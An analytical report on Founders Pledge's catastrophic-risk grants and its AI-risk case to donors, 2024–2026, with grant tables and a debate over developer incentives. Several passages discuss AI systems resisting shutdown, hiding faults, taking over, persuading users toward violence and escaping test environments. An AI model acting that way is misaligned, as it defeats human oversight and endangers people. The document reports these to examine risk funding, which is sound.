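| Tarbell Center | $100,000 | AI journalism |
| Arms Control Negotiation Academy | $100,000 | Teaching arms control experts about AI |
| Brookings and Hoover Institutions | $50,000 | Briefing US officials on the results of US–China AI talks |
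| Inter Mediate | $40,000 | Talks between nuclear experts from rival countries |

The largest grant followed from the charity's own research. Most nuclear work tries to prevent war, and Christian Ruhl, who managed the fund, had argued that donors neglected ways to limit a nuclear war after deterrence fails. His team then developed the grant proposal with Jeffrey Lewis of the Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

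Seven of the ten grants were mainly about AI, or about AI and biosecurity. They came to $990,000, or 59% of the total. None paid for technical research on making AI systems safe, the kind of work done by CHAI, one of the five recommendations of 2019. This fits the fund's thesis, which treats AI largely as a problem for governments and their advisers.

The six grants for talks came to about $930,000. By the charity's own estimate, that is between a quarter and nearly all of what philanthropists spend in a typical year on backchannel diplomacy involving the United States. The field is small enough that the charity's claim to be one of its largest funders is believable.

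Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* gives larger figures for the same year, $10.8 million and 15 grantees. Donors contributed the $10.8 million to the whole programme, which includes both funds and direct gifts to recommended charities. The GCR Fund received $8.25 million of that and paid out the $1.68 million to its ten grantees. The other five grantees presumably received direct gifts or, like METR, money from the patient fund.

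The rest of the gap arose because much of the money arrived late in the year. On 3 December, the GCR Fund still had $7.46 million to spend. Donors had given it more in 2025 than in all its earlier years combined, a sharp rise in interest that its grants do not yet reflect.

Alongside the fund, Founders Pledge co-founded the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, in which several funders pool money for projects too large for any one of them. The consortium received nearly 500 applications and chose 12 projects, for a total of $5.44 million. That total combines money from all the partners, so it can't simply be added to Founders Pledge's own grants.

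### Catastrophic risk beside the other causes

For 2023, Founders Pledge separates members' giving to a cause from their giving to its recommendations in that cause. The table combines its catastrophic-risk figures with those in its *Global health & development* and *Climate change*.

| Cause, 2023 | All charities | Recommended charities | Recommended share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health and development | $92.9 million | $65.8 million | 71% |
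| Global catastrophic risks | $30.3 million | $9.2 million | 30% |
| Climate change | $16.7 million | $6.9 million | 41% |

Members gave $30.3 million to catastrophic-risk charities, nearly twice as much as to climate charities, but about $21 million of it went to organisations that the researchers had not recommended. One or two rich members with firm views of their own could account for much of that $21 million, so it is weak evidence that Founders Pledge's arguments had persuaded people. The $9.2 million that went to recommended organisations is a better measure of the researchers' influence. It was 11% of the $84 million that Founders Pledge's *High-impact giving* reports for all recommendations that year, while global health received 78%.

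Total giving to recommendations then rose to $196 million in 2025, according to Founders Pledge's *Impact Summary* (2026). Giving to catastrophic-risk work does not seem to have risen with it. The GCR Fund granted $1.68 million, and about $2.5 million in programme contributions went elsewhere. If the programme total includes all direct gifts to recommended charities, recommended catastrophic-risk work received at most about $4.2 million, or 2% of the $196 million. The share should recover when the fund spends its balance.

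Founders Pledge's *Meeting the Moment* reports that the Climate Fund received $55.0 million in 2025 and granted $38.8 million. That was nearly seven times what the GCR Fund received and 23 times what it granted. One grant of $22.8 million, more than six times the total the GCR Fund had ever granted, went through DEPLOY/US to strengthen conservative groups that support clean energy. The reasoning was that climate policy built only on Democratic support collapses when Republicans win.

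Global health could also attract money quickly. When the US government suspended foreign aid in early 2025, Founders Pledge and The Life You Can Save, a charity that fights extreme poverty, set up the Rapid Response Fund. *The Life You Can Save and Founders Pledge Launch Rapid Response Fund* describes its aim as keeping effective health programmes running through the cuts. The Rapid Response Fund mobilised over $13 million in six months and closed in August, whereas the GCR Fund had received $10.9 million in more than three years.

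### When priorities should change

In 2025 Founders Pledge's climate lead and global health lead published an op-ed, *When the World Changes, So Should Our Priorities*, about a memo by Bill Gates. Gates had suggested that it might be time to reassess which problems were most neglected, since the climate outlook was improving and global development was short of money. The op-ed defended him, arguing that people should commit to broad goals, such as a future in which everyone can thrive, and reconsider particular causes when needs or funding change.

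The authors thought this now favoured global health. They considered climate to have been "one of the most urgent and underfunded causes imaginable" a few years earlier, but it had since become crowded and well funded, while aid cuts were dismantling systems that millions of people depended on. They did not discuss AI or catastrophic risks, so the op-ed can't explain the charity's work on either.

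They point out that other funders largely replaced Gates when he withdrew from climate philanthropy. This evidence is a little awkward because Founders Pledge was one of those funders. After Breakthrough Energy, which Gates had founded, closed its policy programme in March 2025, the Climate Fund spent $3.5 million to keep some of Breakthrough's former staff at work.

The Climate Fund also planned to grant at least another $40 million in 2026. This is consistent with the op-ed if the fund can still find neglected work within a crowded field. Conservative climate groups, which together received about $30 million a year, are a reasonable example. But donors gave the money for climate, so the fund's managers would presumably have had to spend it there even if they had concluded that malaria was more urgent. Researchers can change direction quickly within a cause, but moving money between causes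 requires donors to change their minds too.

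## How AI risk was explained to entrepreneurs, 2024 to 2026

In 2019 Halstead covered AI in one section of his report on existential risk. Five years later Tom Barnes, another researcher at Founders Pledge, wrote a 140-page report on AI alone, with a condensed version for donors. Barnes had spent part of 2024 on secondment to the UK government as an expert on AI policy. His main lesson was that governments were not ready for dangers he expected very soon. *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes, 2024) introduced the guide on the Effective Altruism Forum on 21 June.

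### The guide's argument

Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* lists six findings. Developers will probably build general, highly capable AI within a couple of decades, and possibly within a few years. Such systems will upend the existing order and bring a wide range of risks, some of them catastrophic. The companies are racing to build them without enough caution given the stakes. Governments lack the money and skill to respond and are vulnerable to regulatory capture by the companies. Philanthropists therefore "can and must step in". The sixth finding is that they should fund four areas: global resilience, government capacity, coordination between major players, and technical safety research.

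The argument is weakest in its step to philanthropists. Donating to fill a gap in the world's defences is a good use of money only if money can fill it. Barnes promised to outline how donations could "cost-effectively reduce risks", but neither his forum post nor the charity's announcement includes an estimate of how much risk a donation removes, or at what price. Halstead's case to members had also lacked this estimate.

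The forecast is hard to score because Barnes defined "advanced AI" loosely. He told a forum reader who asked about the term that he used it much like "transformative AI", which usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Founders Pledge now tells donors that advanced systems are "arriving sooner than expected", so the charity seems to think the longer end of his range was too long.

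His view of the companies has held up well. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers a review for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems passed certain danger thresholds. Governments have changed more since 2024, as Founders Pledge acknowledges in its account of its 2026 grants.

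### Four areas and four organisations

Barnes recommended one organisation for each area. For resilience, he chose the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works with senior officials on AI and biosecurity. For government capacity, he chose the Institute for Law and AI. Its report *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* proposes compulsory insurance for some uses of AI and strict liability for some AI harms, meaning a company would have to pay for damage even if it had taken reasonable care.

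For coordination, Founders Pledge chose the Effective Institutions Project, which tries to bring together the factions in AI policy, connects the major labs with safety researchers, and advises donors. *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance* says that, as far as Founders Pledge knows, no other group was trying to engage large mainstream donors and get the separate camps of AI funders talking. One workshop drew funders who planned to distribute hundreds of millions of dollars in 2024. If the project's advice improved even 1% of $200 million, it would have redirected $2 million. Supporting the project is a bet on influencing other people's money, as is Founders Pledge's work with its own members.

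For technical safety, Barnes recommended FAR AI, which does research and helps build the field. Founders Pledge's *FAR AI* points out that users can still write prompts that get around current systems' safeguards, and that nobody understands the systems well enough to fix this rigorously.

Soon after this recommendation, other funders also committed money to FAR.AI. FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that it had obtained those commitments during 2025. The funders included Coefficient Giving and the Georgetown think tank that Founders Pledge had recommended in 2019. Members' donations in 2024 may have helped early, but members giving now have reason to ask what their money would add.

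### Why resilience

Resilience was the least familiar of the four areas, and Founders Pledge explained it with a comparison to fire safety. A careful owner tries to prevent fires, but also installs smoke alarms, keeps extinguishers within reach and plans an evacuation. Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* applies this to AI with three layers of defence:

- prevention makes it less likely that anyone deploys a dangerous system;
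- response makes it less likely that the system gains power worldwide;
- resilience makes it less likely that a worldwide catastrophe permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

The chance of the worst outcome is the product of the chances that each layer fails, given that the layers before it have failed. Suppose these chances are 20%, 50% and 50%. The worst outcome then has a 5% chance, and halving any one of the three lowers it to 2.5%. A donor should therefore look for the layer where halving the chance of failure costs least. Founders Pledge thinks most money and attention go to prevention, so the easy projects in the other two layers may still be available.

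It describes the aim as raising the "takeover threshold", the level of capability at which an AI system could disempower humanity. Its suggestions include reliable ways to shut systems down, training key officials to resist blackmail and manipulation, and keeping AI away from nuclear weapons. Stronger defences against pandemics would also help, since a hostile system might use a pandemic as a weapon, and they would be useful even if no such system appeared.

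The charity also argues that resilience is probably more tractable than prevention, because competition makes dangerous deployments hard to stop and governments already know something about managing crises. This is plausible for the next few years. But if AI systems keep improving, a higher threshold only delays when they reach it, and the delay helps mainly if someone uses it to make the systems safe.

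The Global Catastrophic Risks Fund granted $156,770 to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, to study how the US government could detect early warnings of an AI incident and contain it. Most of that work belongs to the response layer as Founders Pledge defines it, but the charity now seems to use "resilience" for everything that happens after deployment.

### Do developers share the risk?

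Matthew Barnett made the most substantial criticism of the guide in three comments below Barnes's announcement on 24 June. The condensed guide had compared AI companies to chemical firms that pollute rivers. In this comparison, the companies collect the profits while society bears the costs (a negative externality), and competition pushes even well-meaning firms to cut corners.

Barnett answered that AI is not unusual in having externalities, and that an existential risk would fall on the developers too. He found it unclear why rational, fully informed developers would race towards their own deaths. He thought the real problem was ignorance, because nobody can predict what widespread use of AI will do over decades. The distinction affects policy, because a tax or similar regulation suits an externality, whereas ignorance calls for more research into what AI will do.

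An externality remains, however, even when a company's own staff share the risk. Suppose a new system would earn a company $10 billion but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. If the company has 1,000 employees who each value their life at $10 million, the expected cost to them is $1 million. The expected cost to the world's 8 billion people is $800 billion, even if each life is valued at only $1 million. The company would therefore gain by going ahead, despite the large expected loss to the world. Barnett's argument works better for large and obvious risks, since few people would accept an even chance of death for any profit.

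Even then, a developer who stops alone may give up the profit and still face the danger from a rival's system. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. People who share a risk and can't stop alone would sign such a statement. Signing required little of them, but together with the weakened pause commitments, it suggests that ignorance is only part of the explanation.

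Barnett also disputed a passage in the full report about having to align AI "on the first try". He expected the first general systems to be too weak to take over, which would give people many chances to learn from failures before the systems became more powerful than humanity. The guide warned that a misaligned system would expect humans to shut it down, so it would act against them first. Weak systems can't do this successfully, so Barnett is right that there will be practice attempts. But the practice helps only if stronger systems fail in similar ways, and they might hide their faults better.

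His last objection was that an AI with alien goals need not steal or manipulate, because trade, compromise and the courts usually serve selfish people well enough. Founders Pledge has some sympathy with this idea, and in its article on resilience it suggests guaranteeing misaligned systems some resources so that they gain more from cooperating than from a takeover. But people mostly obey the law when they are too weak to rewrite it, and the guide is about systems that may be strong enough to do so.

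Barnes answered the question about definitions but did not reply to Barnett in the thread. In *Tom Barnes on How to Build a Resilient World*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about the guide, he did discuss whether the "classic story" of an AI race is true.

### The five grants of early 2026

By mid-2026 Founders Pledge was giving donors a more immediate reason to act. In *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), senior researcher Sammy Martin writes that the charity made its grants because the risks of frontier AI are "no longer hypothetical". His example is Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could break into computer networks by itself, faster and more reliably than most human specialists.

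That example supports the phrase for hacking, but Martin still relied on predictions for the next few years when it came to systems that help make catastrophic bioweapons or undermine human oversight. None of the five grants deals specifically with hacking.

| Recipient | From the GCR Fund | From members | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $400,000 | $100,000 | Tests of whether AI systems manipulate people |
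| Apart Research | $100,000 | $100,000 | A six-month team running similar tests |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | none | A public dashboard of comparable test results |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | none | Polling and communications to defend British AI safety policy |
| Future Matters | $301,600 | none | Coordination among about 130 organisations |
| Total | $964,600 | $200,000 | |

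The total is $1,164,600. Founders Pledge says the GCR Fund "directed" over $1 million, which is true only if members' own gifts count. The Fund's share was about 13% of the balance it reported the previous December, and nearly as much as all its AI-related grants in 2025 combined.

About two-thirds of the money went toward closing what the charity calls the capacity gap. Regulators have gained authority over frontier models, but their teams are small and often can't test for the right risks or compare results. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models, was due to gain enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June directed the government to test frontier models for hacking ability before release, with up to 30 days of early access.

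FAR.AI had already used such tests to find that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused when a user asked directly for the same thing. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. This is the best evidence of results behind any of the five grants, though a company can fix a model's behavior on the topics in a published test without fixing the underlying tendency.

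FAR.AI and Apart were both preparing manipulation tests for the AI Office before the August deadline. The charity argued that they needed funding urgently. This partly answers the worry about FAR.AI's $30 million, since large funders can be slow and their money may already have been promised to other projects. The EvalEval grant addresses inconsistent benchmark results. Two groups can run the same model on the same benchmark and get different scores because neither records the testing conditions. The coalition has written a common format, which the American government's testing centre, CAISI, has adopted.

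The remaining third went to durability, which meant keeping governments from dismantling the institutions that would use these tests and keeping safety groups from duplicating one another's work. Martin thought that political support for the UK's AI Security Institute had weakened, and that defending it would cost far less than rebuilding it. When Claude Mythos came out, dozens of safety organisations each worked out a response separately, and some contradicted one another in public. Future Matters, a Berlin non-profit, runs standing groups where these organisations can agree on a shared response.

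Martin also wrote that capable models force governments to respond "whatever the politics". This claim is hard to reconcile with the British grant, which the charity made because politics might undo the response.

At about $5,000 a life, the best health charities would save about 233 people with the money spent on these five grants. To match that while counting only people alive today, the grants together would have to reduce the chance of everyone dying by about 3 in 100 million. That seems a low bar for work that helps a regulator test the most dangerous models, but it is harder to judge whether a newsroom and some opinion polls would meet it.

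The EU's powers took effect on schedule. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Martin was therefore right to expect a regulator that needed technical help. But the reported cases concern containment, so we can learn little from them about the manipulation tests that the grants funded.

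### Dinners, retreats and two members' reasons

Founders Pledge also makes its case in person, at events where AI is one of several subjects. Its *Our Community* reports 26 events in 2025, attended by 790 members. Jan Beckers, a German investor and founder, hosted a private dinner in Berlin about the safety and governance of advanced AI and what philanthropy could do. Other dinners featured David Miliband of the International Rescue Committee, the climate philanthropist Tom Steyer and the global health expert Atul Gawande. Two retreats, in the French Alps and on an Italian island, each drew more than 30 members, who discussed subjects including state failure and resilience.

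The impact reports put more weight on governments than Barnes had. In his guide, Barnes blamed large technology companies for the race, while the impact report for 2024 warned of an "AI Manhattan Project" and printed a photograph of a scientist beside an assembled atomic bomb. It cited a recommendation to the US Congress that the country fund a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence. Nuclear weapons are easier to picture than a misaligned objective, and the emphasis on governments fits the GCR Fund's focus on rival powers.

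Some members responded by donating. Six joined the Fund in a $550,000 grant to launch Global Shield, which lobbies governments to prepare for catastrophes of all kinds. Giving to the catastrophic-risk programme grew by 277% in 2025, although a few large donors could account for the increase.

Jean-Baptiste Rudelle, an entrepreneur, said he supports the GCR Fund because advanced AI and geopolitical tension "make this decade uniquely decisive". He saw resilience as one of the few ways to reduce unlikely but extreme risks to humanity's future. Erik Byrenius, founding partner of the investment firm Mudcake, used to prefer charities with proven short-term results. He says Founders Pledge persuaded him of the value of uncertain projects with a large upside, and he now gives as a venture investor would, expecting a few successes to make up for many failures.

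Neither testimonial mentions the enormous numbers of future people that the charity's earlier case had relied on. Byrenius doesn't mention AI either, and his reasoning would support an untested malaria vaccine equally well. The charity chose these testimonials, so they are better evidence of how it likes to present the Fund than of what most members think.

### Pledges from the AI industry

In 2026 the AI industry also became a major source of pledges. Wired reported in August that founders had pledged $4 billion through the charity so far that year, and that the AI industry accounted for about a third of the lifetime total. Members had pledged over $10 billion by January 2025, so the total should now be at least $14 billion and the industry's part at least $4.7 billion. These figures are estimates of what shares may one day sell for, and they could shrink quickly if AI companies lost value.

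One of the new pledgers was David Silver, a well-known researcher who left Google DeepMind to start the AI company Ineffable Intelligence (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*). He intends to support work on malaria, among other causes. His choice suggests that more money from AI doesn't necessarily mean more money for AI safety, since members decide where their donations go and people who build AI may have ordinary ideas about charity.

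The pledges also give Founders Pledge a financial interest in companies that Barnes accused of racing without proper caution. A slower industry might be safer but leave members with less to donate. The charity barely had this conflict of interest in 2019. There is no sign that it has softened the research, and Martin named products from Google and Anthropic when he described the dangers.

Wired's subtitle, reproduced in WorldPing's *These AI Barons Are Ready to Give Away Their Fortunes*, calls the new donors' plans a "multi-billion-dollar pinky promise". That is a little unfair to a legally binding pledge, but it suits some others. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised 80% of their wealth. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reported that they held about $99 billion in shares and that the company described the pledge in its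 own filing as voluntary and revocable. A binding pledge at Founders Pledge's 2% minimum would secure about $2 billion of the same fortune. The voluntary promise is worth more in expectation if there is better than a 1 in 40 chance that the founders keep it in full.

Goldberg addressed this new wealth in August 2026 in *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists*, written with Nick Allardice, the head of GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households. The article was about slow giving and discussed AI only as the source of the money. Allardice and Goldberg (2026) warned that newly rich donors would put shares into donor-advised funds and then delay choosing a charity. American funds of this kind hold over $300 billion and have no legal duty to pay any of it out. Many providers earn fees on the money they hold, so they gain nothing by distributing it.

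Allardice and Goldberg note that private foundations must distribute at least 5% of their assets a year. Donor-advised funds pay out about a quarter on average, but a substantial part of that only moves to other donor-advised funds. The stronger complaint is about accounts that have sat untouched for years. Allardice and Goldberg want providers that actively make grants and independent evaluators who compare causes, which fairly describes what Founders Pledge offers. Its own Patient Philanthropy Fund deliberately holds donations back, and the article does not discuss when waiting is wise.
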